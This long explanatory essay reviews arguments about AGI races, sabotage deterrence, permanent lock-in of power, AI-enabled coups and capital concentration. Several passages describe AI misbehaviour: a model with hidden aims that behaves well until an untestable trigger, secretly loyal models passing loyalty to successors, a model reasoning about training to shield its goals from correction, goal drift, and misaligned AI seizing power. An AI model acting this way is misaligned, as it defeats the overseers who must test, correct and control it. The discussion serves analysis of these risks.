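Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Fearon expects AGI to help its owner take territory from the others, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. AGI could also help its owner take territory that a nuclear power cares about less than its own survival. For example, China could use better targeting to disable American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Even if Fearon is completely right, his argument gives Americans and Chinese a reason not to fear conquest by each other, but little comfort to a country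 with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

### Turning AGI into power

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, takes it for granted that AGI is imminent or already exists. It concludes that building AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant. The country would still have to convert AGI into wealth, power and influence. AGI would have to be good at particular valuable tasks and do them more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not. CNAS names five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance:

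1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. more control over the information that people around the world receive
3. new weapons and other military abilities
4. AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or escape human control on a large scale
5. knock-on effects on politics

Only the third is directly military, and it depends partly on the first, since making weapons takes productive capacity. Control of information might let a leader win without fighting, but Fearon considers it fanciful that AGI could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted. He expects more distrust and division instead.

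The last two mechanisms could hurt the country that is ahead. It would be the first to face a loss of control over its most advanced systems and, if AGI replaced its workers, the political effects of mass unemployment. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare programmes to cushion society against AGI. A lead in AI might therefore reduce a country's power for a time, a possibility that the arguments from compressed weapons research leave out.

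CNAS also divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. A rival that wanted to stop the leader would do best to act in the second phase, before the leader could use AGI to defend itself. But CNAS warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A government might then attack too early, over a system that was nowhere near AGI, or not realise that the second phase had come until it was over.

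### What rivals could do first

A follower can race harder, steal the leader's technology, sabotage its projects or attack them. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. It also recommends that American officials rehearse when and how they would try to block a Chinese AGI project. Chinese planners could reasonably assume that Americans are considering such plans, and might make similar plans themselves.

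These options are a large part of why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe the leader would struggle to get a wide enough lead, since its rivals would do everything they could to prevent one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, who argue that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier takes more effort than catching up with it.

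Theft would be hard to stop. On a five-level scale of security, only the highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three and think that reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. They call their conclusion uncertain, partly because AI may turn out to help defenders more than attackers. Events of the past few years support their view that copying is hard to prevent. There is no comparable evidence about sabotage, since no government is publicly known to have crippled another country's frontier AI project.

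Karl Mueller, who wrote the chapter on preventing such attacks in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, questions whether China would want to attack. China might prefer to let American companies make the discoveries, then steal the results and put them to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy the research it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

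Mueller sees three ways to discourage a rival that wants to attack. The leader could protect its laboratories, data centres and power supply; threaten retaliation; or offer something, such as shared technology, in return for restraint. Protection is expensive and may slow the leader's research, and an attacker can look for whatever the leader left unprotected. Retaliation requires knowing who was responsible, which may be hard to establish after a cyberattack or an unexplained fire.

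### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a strategy on such attacks in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the strategy mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that has restrained nuclear powers.

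Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a situation in which a state that tried to build superintelligence could expect its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals might start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. If every major power expected this, none would have a reason to try to build it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such threats are much cheaper than an all-out race and more likely to keep a country safe.

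Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to punish the use of a weapon, which nobody could overlook, but under MAIM they have to prevent research. To do that, each side must find out what the other is doing, decide that it has gone too far and do enough damage to stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see problems at every stage. A government might wrongly conclude that its rival was training a dangerous system in a particular data centre, bomb it and start a nuclear war. Even in wartime, states have seldom managed to do severe, targeted damage with cyberattacks. AI projects could also use their own systems to find and repair security weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

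Better security would make models harder to steal, but it would also take away a rival's less violent ways of interfering, such as sabotage and cyberattacks. If those no longer worked, a government that felt threatened would have to choose between missile strikes and doing nothing.

The threat also works only on governments that take superintelligence seriously, because others won't expect anyone to bomb a data centre over it. The arrangement would probably be temporary. As algorithms and chips improve and developers learn to spread training over many sites, they will eventually be able to build more advanced AI without large data centres for a rival to hit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention that countries locked in mutual sabotage might train their AI to seek power over enemies, which could make it harder to control.

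They still think deterrence deserves study, because it could buy time for safety research and diplomacy. They can't say whether it would carry a higher risk of nuclear war than a race would.

### The payoffs of racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show why two countries might race even though both would prefer not to. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for the country making the choice.

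| What happens | Value according to advocates of racing | Value according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the advocates' numbers, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't race, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival does. But if both race, each gets 2, when each would have gotten 3 if neither had raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a two-way race because of the risk of catastrophe, and to racing alone because it may not bring dominance.

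Their changes weaken the case for racing but don't remove it. A country now does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. A country with no influence over its rival should therefore race if there is any chance that the rival will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that countries do influence each other. If racing would certainly make the rival race too, it has a payoff of 1, and holding back has a higher payoff as long as the chance that the rival races anyway is below two thirds. They warn against relying on the exact numbers, so the two-thirds threshold is only an illustration. Their main claim is that a country can lower that chance by showing restraint, and that deterrence or cooperation can lower it further.

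Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic. Tan models two countries that are already racing and must decide whether to deploy AGI before they know it is safe. The one that deploys first becomes the leader. The payoffs are:

Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of a safe AGI, S is the share of it that goes to the follower, and π is the probability that the AGI is safe. D is what a catastrophe would cost each country, and I is the cost of deployment. Both countries suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above:

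I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The leader expects to gain from deployment, however, only if V is above:

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

When V is between the two, each country would rather deploy than let its rival do so, even though it expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls this the "suicide region".

For example, suppose that AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, the follower gets none of the benefit, deployment costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 100. The suicide region covers values of V from 1.25 to 26.25. If V is 10, the leader's expected payoff is 8 − 20 − 1, or −13, and the follower's is −20, so each country wants to lead. If the cost of a catastrophe doubles to 200, the payoffs fall to −33 and −40, and the suicide region extends to 51.25. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe makes racing more irrational but doesn't weaken the incentive to lead, because both payoffs fall by the same amount and the leader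 is still ahead by 7.

The result depends on Tan's follower payoff, which assumes that if a country waits, its rival is certain to deploy. If the rival instead deploys with probability q, and nothing happens otherwise, a country in the first example loses 20q on average by waiting and 13 by deploying, so deploying is better only if q is above 65%. If the loss from a catastrophe is 200, q would have to be above 82.5%. A worse catastrophe therefore does make countries more cautious, unless they are sure that their rival will deploy.

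Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. In the example, this happens when q is 0. Tan treats AGI as the opposite case because the race has already begun and each side expects the other to speed up. An earlier RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon starts before that point, when both countries can still choose to cooperate. In that model, restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of being first.

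Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, which Fearon and Weisiger would dispute. The race doesn't depend on this assumption, because in the first example leading is better than following as long as the follower's share is below about 44%. Countries that don't fear conquest might still rush to deploy an unsafe system because the economic prize for being first is large.

The incentive to race grows if each country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. The catastrophe terms then no longer cancel, so the worse a catastrophe would be, the more reason each country has to go first. If a country thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, counting a catastrophe as a loss of 100 adds 10 to the value of leading. Both countries may believe their own AGI is more likely to be safe, although at least one must be wrong. Tan notes that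 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all defended their own haste in similar terms.

### How expecting permanent defeat could cause a war

A country that expects to lose for good has less to lose by fighting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it values independence at 100, a war at 40 and permanent subjection at 0. If it thinks the leader has a 70% chance of gaining permanent control, waiting is worth 30, so war looks better. If it thinks it could later recover from losing the race, and values that outcome at 50, waiting is worth 65 and looks better than war. The leader's chance of winning is 70% in both cases, so the different choice comes entirely from the country's belief about how long defeat would last.

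Mueller thinks peace depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on how close it really is. In the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. The Cold War superpowers had many years to develop hotlines and habits of restraint, but advances in AI could change rivals' positions within weeks or months. The leading state might also attack to protect its monopoly, though the United States chose not to when it alone had nuclear weapons.

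AI makes misjudgement more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count missiles and planes but have no good way to measure a rival's AI. Two countries might go to war because each thought it was stronger, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its forces. Even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quick to launch in a crisis. Taiwan adds to the danger because China claims it and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

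Rendall and colleagues also see a reason for calm in policymakers' tendency to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Warnings that the losers will be helpless make that dismissal less likely. Weisiger thinks military AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. If he is right, Aschenbrenner and Amodei could make war more likely even if they are wrong about the weapons.

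Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war. The more decisive the military advantage would be, the stronger China's reason to attack before the United States had it. The United States could avoid such a war if China didn't notice its progress, had no effective way to attack, or believed an American promise not to use the advantage. Aschenbrenner's public warnings make it less likely that China would fail to notice.

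### Would faster development be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her volume with colleagues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. When states can't tell how capable a rival is or what it intends, they assume the worst. Each then arms against the other, which makes both feel less safe. Between 1945 and 1962, similar uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union, including those over Berlin and Cuba.

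Kreps concludes that faster and more open development could make relations steadier by shortening that period. AGI might then help governments simulate how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and discover dangers their own planners had missed. If rivals used similar simulations, they might agree about what was likely to happen, even if they still wanted different things.

Her argument depends on openness as much as speed, because she assumes that governments and leading companies can follow each other's progress through published tests, computing capacity and similar signs. Yet evaluators who could test Chinese models openly in 2026 still disagreed by months about how far behind those models were. Governments know even less about models that companies haven't released.

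Brundage expects fierce competition to lead to corner-cutting and rushed decisions, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racing to encourage secrecy. Kreps acknowledges that a country that reveals its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival doesn't, so she proposes small, checkable steps towards openness instead of full disclosure.

Openness may work better early in a race than at the end. Tan finds that reliable monitoring would let a leader slow down and work on safety while its rival was far behind. But a country that saw its rival about to deploy AGI might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. To prevent this, Tan would combine monitoring with an agreement to share the benefits.

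The case for speeding up also depends on how far away AGI is. Kreps assumes another 15 to 30 years, long enough for many crises. Brundage expects AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short even without speeding up, and governments will have very little time to agree on what to show each other.

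## How could a dominant power keep its position for good?

Earlier empires seemed unbeatable for a time and then lost their position. AGI might change this for a country that has already outgrown or disarmed its rivals. To assess this, *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) starts with four things that have ended governments' rule: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion.

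### Why past rulers fell

Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without fighting it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. As Bostrom noted, a power that controlled the whole world would face neither danger.

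Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg calculated that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged, so something else usually removes dictators first. North Korea's Kim family has ruled since 1948 and survived two successions. In 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), Stephen Clare suggests that a dictator could avoid the problem of succession by leaving the army and police to an AI with fixed instructions.

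New technology can favour new values or new groups. Farming led to more hierarchical societies, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when no major inventions are left to make.

When rebellions succeed, it is usually because soldiers and police join them or stand aside. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes this as a check on governments, since security forces can refuse orders and may let a government fall if it harms the people they come from. A government with loyal AI soldiers would no longer face that check.

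### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the long-term future is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial chance of happening afterwards. The probabilities are those that an observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours, so lock-in doesn't depend on what people believe at the time.

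The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as the point when key features of civilisation become almost impossible to change, but this doesn't specify for whom. A newer definition includes cases where a dictator could free everyone tomorrow but is certain never to do it. It also includes human extinction.

Things other than a power difference could also become permanent, such as an institution that guarantees elections. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill is more concerned with whether values last than with whether a particular regime does. For a dominated country, the regime may matter more, because the dominant power could change its ideology completely and still be dominant.

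### Storing the goals

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. That is more than most definitions of AGI require, but well short of superintelligence.

The dominant power first records what it wants. A written constitution leaves gaps. The Bible, for example, doesn't address technologies its writers never imagined, and nobody can ask them now. An AI that had studied the founders' views in detail could answer such questions, and so could a digital copy of a founder's brain, if anyone learns to make one.

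The institution then has to protect this record from decay. Suppose it keeps several copies, each bit of each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, and once a year it restores whatever the majority of copies contain. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong about a given bit is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is 0.03%. With five copies it falls to 0.001%, and with nine to about one in 80 million. Real storage is much more reliable, and there are more efficient ways to correct digital errors than simple copying.

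An institution can also protect calculations by running each part several times and using the most common answer. A calculation of w steps then takes roughly w log w steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the number of times each step must be run.

This assumes that errors occur independently. But a meteorite that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside it, so the institution would have to spread its copies around the world and eventually into space.

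### Building AI that follows them

The institution also needs AI that reliably pursues the recorded goals, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Finnveden and colleagues think it would be enough to solve an easier version of this alignment problem. The systems would only need to be human-level, with goals close to the founders'. They could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant power could ban anything better.

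But a country in a close race can't rely on slow and expensive AI. If it wins through an intelligence explosion, it has to control much stronger systems before it can slow down. If people deploy AGI widely before solving alignment, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, including the country that built it.

### Checking for drift

Error correction keeps data intact, but an AI working in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals. As a safeguard, whenever the institution faced an important decision, it could start up a copy of the AI as it was at the founding and tell it only what it needed to know. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

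The institution could reduce the influence of any one briefing by informing several copies in different ways and taking a majority vote. If each copy independently has a 10% chance of misjudging the case, a majority of nine will be wrong only about 0.09% of the time. But the vote doesn't help if a single argument misleads all the copies.

To handle arguments like that, Finnveden and colleagues propose having less-informed copies of the AI supervise the more experienced ones. A very cautious institution could go further and keep its AI away from troublesome ideas, forbid philosophy that might produce more of them, or halt technological progress. A completely stagnant civilisation could fairly easily last millions of years on Earth, but it might be unable to leave before the sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

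Testing could also miss an AI with hidden aims that behaved well until it saw something testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The AI could recognise the factors by multiplying them, but no tester could find them. To guard against this, the institution could supervise the AI closely whenever an unprecedented input appeared, or examine its internal workings for hidden goals. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. They are less sure of this and of alignment than of the other steps.

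### Suppressing disruption

Ord put the risk that a natural disaster ends human civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 this century. At that rate, a civilisation would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilisation should do better, since it wouldn't need crops or sunlight and couldn't catch human diseases.

A dominant power might find it harder to guard against people than against asteroids. The most extreme method that Finnveden and colleagues consider, short of replacing the population, is to assign an AI to watch each person at all times. In 2022, renting hardware that could perhaps match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion a year. Estimates of how fast computing prices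 have fallen in the past range from sixfold to 300-fold per decade, so a 100-fold drop could take from eight to 26 years.

The institution could probably keep its position with much less. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving to settle space beyond its reach. Finnveden and colleagues are most unsure about hacking, which might do more damage in a world with a single centre of power.

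### What the argument doesn't establish

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that lasting control is feasible, not that it is likely. Its conclusion depends on someone solving alignment. Its claim that control could last for millions or trillions of years also assumes an institution that already has uncontested economic and military dominance, perhaps because most of the world's major powers agreed to create it. The argument therefore can't support the earlier claim that a lead in AI would become dominance.

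Clare puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what he calls a highly simplified calculation. MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that people will become able this century to control the future very extensively, and that some will try. These views are compatible, because totalitarianism is only one of many things people could make permanent.

### How ten years could become forever

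MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An event has this effect if it could easily have gone differently, its consequences last for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime, and they predictably make the future better or worse. He adds that rulers might bring this about by living indefinitely, altering their own minds so that they could never change certain beliefs, or designing the next generation to approve of them. If they knew that no citizen would ever rebel, they wouldn't need surveillance.

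Rulers also wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. Suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They could use that time to secure the next 20 years, and those 20 years to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Longer periods alone aren't enough for rulers to keep power for good. The table below compares two cases in which each period is twice as long as the one before. In the first, the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in every period. In the second, the chance starts at 10% and halves each period.

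| Periods completed | Years in power | Still ruling, if the risk per period stays at 10% | Still ruling, if the risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | about 10.5 million | 12% | 81% |

If the rulers' risk of losing power stays at 10% per period, they are certain to lose it eventually, even though the risk per year keeps falling. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, they have about an 81% chance of ruling forever. Escape velocity therefore requires the risk per period to shrink fast enough that the sum of all future risks is finite.

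Finnveden and colleagues give some reasons why a dominant institution might keep its position for good. It would learn from experience how to build more stable AI, and it could spread the cost over centuries. Its founders could also postpone decisions about which values to fix. They would have a strong reason to begin, because AGI might speed up politics as well as research. If events moved 100 times faster, rulers would face a century of wars and coups every year, and would need unusual stability just to live out their lives.

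### A balance of power that nobody can change

Power differences could also become permanent without a single ruler. Under defence-dominance, holding territory is much easier and cheaper than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers learned to overcome them. MacAskill suggests that if defence still had the advantage at technological maturity, no later invention could end that advantage, and everyone could keep what they held at that point.

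He thinks this could happen if people settle other star systems and those systems are easy to defend. An early lead could then last, as in Davidson's argument about the solar system, whether settlers kept whatever they reached first or governments auctioned star systems to the richest bidders. A country with 1% of the territory would be safe from invasion but could never catch up unless others sold or gave it more.

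The division could come soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. Nobody knows whether a star system would be easy to defend against an equally advanced attacker.

Credible threats might have a similar effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), suggest that AI could let countries commit irrevocably to retaliate against weapons of mass destruction, even when retaliation would hurt them too. Fearon expects nuclear weapons to protect the great powers from conquest after AGI. If such protection became permanent, the United States and China might never dominate each other, and countries that started with little power would remain weak.

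### Do AI systems keep their goals?

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) provide some early evidence about whether AI agents drift from their goals. They told agents to maximise profits in a simulated stock market, then pressured them with news and messages to favour the environment instead. Every model tested except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal for 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several picked up the drift from its record. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across all the takeover experiments.

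The newest of these models date from late 2025, and the test lasted only 30 trading steps, far short of a million years. But the result points to a weakness in the plan to consult reset copies. A fresh copy needs information about the present, and if that information comes from systems that have drifted, the copy may drift too. Briefing several copies differently helps only if at least some of the information comes from an uncorrupted source.

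A model might also resist attempts to change it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions would affect later training. It appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. An institution might welcome such loyalty, but the same reasoning could lead the model to protect a mistaken goal from correction.

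Goals can also persist without anyone planning it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that developers train new models partly on text from old ones, which can pass on attitudes even after the text is filtered. During a rapid intelligence explosion, hurried staff might reuse the existing rules for AI behaviour as a safe default. OpenAI writes its rules for models up to three months ahead, so a far more powerful system might follow rules that weren't meant for it.

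### Would the rulers stay united?

MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. But Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of a human brain might fight one another, because each would pursue its own happiness. Each copy of Stalin would also want to be the one in charge.

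Purpose-built AI might avoid this, but its human founders would still have to agree on its goals. Finnveden and colleagues think reaching agreement would be a much bigger obstacle than the economic cost, although an AI designed to enforce a compromise might make agreement easier.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that authoritarian governments will find AI harder to control than people, because AI doesn't feel loyalty or fear punishment as human officials do. These governments would also have to deal with citizens who had lost their jobs to AI. The objection is strong if alignment fails, since the regime would have replaced its human supporters with something it couldn't control, but an aligned AI wouldn't need to fear punishment to obey.

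### What if the leader wants to keep its options open?

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps almost nobody would create an institution they could never change. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, hopes that leaders might put off irreversible choices in small steps. A country that led in AI could pause development for a month, decide it needed longer to think, and extend the pause. One reader replied that the argument for escape velocity holds the rulers' motives constant, whereas people who stop to reflect may change theirs. A dictator's motives could also change, which is one way a long hold on power could end.

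An open-minded leader could still be dominant, and other countries would depend on its goodwill for as long as it went on reflecting.

A society may also find it hard to stay flexible. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, argues that an open society keeps getting new chances to lock something in, and that a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it last indefinitely. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1% a year, about 63% of open societies would lock something in within 1,000 years. But an open society could also make lock-in less likely over time. If the yearly chance fell fast enough, the society might never lock anything in, just as a ruler might never be overthrown if the yearly chance of overthrow fell fast enough.

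### Competition and decay

Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point of his case that this could be the most important century in history. He thinks technology could largely remove ageing, natural disasters and disorder as causes of change, but he is less confident that it could remove competition between societies. Competition might end through conquest, a negotiated division of the galaxy, or settlements that are easy to defend. If it doesn't end, the most productive and aggressive beings may populate most of the galaxy. No country would then be sure of keeping its position, though the kind of winner would be predictable.

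Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects more broadly that immortality produces neither dominance nor stable values. He notes that until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria clearly compete. Cities and nations also seem roughly immortal, but their values often change. He also expects competition from aliens in about a billion years, though that would not help a conquered country before then.

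In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson argues that large systems decay from within. As engineers add features to a program, its parts come to depend on one another, until changing anything is so hard that they replace the whole program. Legal systems grow tangled similarly. He cites a 2023 study that found premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. His evidence on companies is mixed, since older firms grow more slowly but don't seem to die at a higher rate.

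Error correction wouldn't prevent this kind of decay, because a program kept exactly as it was may no longer suit the world around it. A dominant power could avoid the decay by stopping the world from changing, or it could tolerate it, since an inefficient government can survive for a long time if nobody can replace it. Nearly all of Hanson's examples come from systems that had rivals or successors waiting, so they can't show how long a government without any would last.

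In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggested preventing lock-in by limiting how populous any one country could become and by spending a long period on reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to enforce these measures could itself lock in the world's values, and would probably do so much sooner than competition would.

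## Could a company, a faction or the owners of capital become impossible to remove?

Even a ruler whose country dominates the world can lose power at home if enough people refuse to work for him. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor of Germany. The army declined to defend the elected government, which fled. But many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to pay him, and around 12 million workers joined a general strike. Kapp resigned after four days.

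A plotter with enough AI might not need any of these people. AI systems could run the ministries, payment systems and power stations, and fly drones in place of soldiers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three things that would make such a coup easier. Davidson also discusses them in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

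A leader, such as a president, could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey the leader personally instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them while it appeared to serve its customers. If that model helped build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army might then buy weapons that already secretly obeyed that person. Finally, a few people with exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, strategy and weapons design would have the help of a huge staff without having to recruit one.

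Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 95% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is less than 1%. If 100 copies of one AI model replaced the officers, they would probably all make the same choice, so the chance that all of them obey would be close to 95%. Real officers' choices aren't independent, since many wait to see which side is winning, but a plotter still has to worry about each officer. But if the model reliably refuses illegal orders, all the copies will refuse.

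The writer L Rudolf L is unsure whether AI would make coups easier. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), he notes that a coup would need fewer people to go along with it, but that code could limit who commands an AI army more tightly than social norms limit who commands today's armies.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and governments to make official AI systems follow the law rather than one person. They also want audits that check AI systems for secret loyalties, and broader access to the strongest systems so that no small group has them to itself. Audits may be the hardest part, because a secret loyalty might not show up in tests.

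A dispute in early 2026 showed that governments and companies may disagree about what military AI should refuse to do. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's contract originally required the Pentagon to follow the company's usage policy. In January the Pentagon asked to use the models for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic wanted a guarantee that they would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision, and the Pentagon refused. A company that can veto military uses of AI is a check on the government, but it holds that power without being elected.

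Plotters' own AI could also take power for itself if it were misaligned. A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a post about the report on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it.

### What workers would lose besides wages

Workers could lose their influence without a coup. L Rudolf L notes that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded project to powered flight. Talented people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise and often unwilling to work on someone else's idea. AI systems have none of these drawbacks, because anyone with enough chips can run copies of the best one. Whoever had the most capital when AI replaced labour could then buy superhuman work in any field, and a newcomer with ability but no money could not compete.

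One reader objected that Google had more money, data and chips than its rivals but had still fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. But Google fell behind while AI companies were competing for human researchers, and L Rudolf L's argument is about a time when they no longer need any.

He later reworked the essay for "the intelligence curse", the argument that rulers who don't need people's work have little reason to look after them. He notes that even feudal lords needed their peasants alive.

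L Rudolf L's main concern is that people could live comfortably and still have no way to change their position or their society. He is less worried about poverty. He calculates that American billionaires' wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold for 1% of it to provide $500,000 to everyone on Earth. That is only 16 doublings, which would not take long if the economy doubled every few months.

### Two households without wages

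Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), explain why such gaps might stop correcting themselves. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when owners accumulate machines faster than the number of workers grows, each extra machine earns less and wages rise as workers become more valuable. But if robots can operate the machines, owners can keep accumulating them without driving returns down in this way.

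Consider two households that earn no wages and live on the income from their capital. If the first saves a share s₁ of that income, the second saves s₂, and both earn a return r, the ratio of their wealth after t years is:

Starting ratio × ((1 + s₁r) / (1 + s₂r))ᵗ

Suppose they start with equal wealth, and the first household saves 80% of its income while the second saves 40%.

| Years | Wealth ratio if capital earns 10% a year | Wealth ratio if capital earns 30% a year |
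|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 6.6 | about 160 |
| 100 | 44 | about 26,000 |

Faster growth widens the gap sooner, though the second household isn't poor. At a 30% return, its wealth grows almost 290-fold in 50 years. A household that starts with nothing would still have nothing unless someone gave it capital.

If both households saved the same share, the ratio would never change. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes this version of the argument, in which everyone has equally good AI investment advisers and earns the same return, so everyone keeps their place.

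Under the formula, a poorer household can also overtake a richer one. If the high saver started with a tenth of the other household's wealth, it would catch up in 61 years at a 10% return and in 23 years at 30%. The current ranking by wealth is permanent only if the rich save at least as large a share as everyone else and earn returns at least as high. Trammell and Patel expect them to do both. Many fast-growing companies are private, and only large investors can buy into them. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025.

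Income and wealth would be very unequal from the start. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Owning a home would not help much, because a cheap house is of little use to an economy of robots and data centres.

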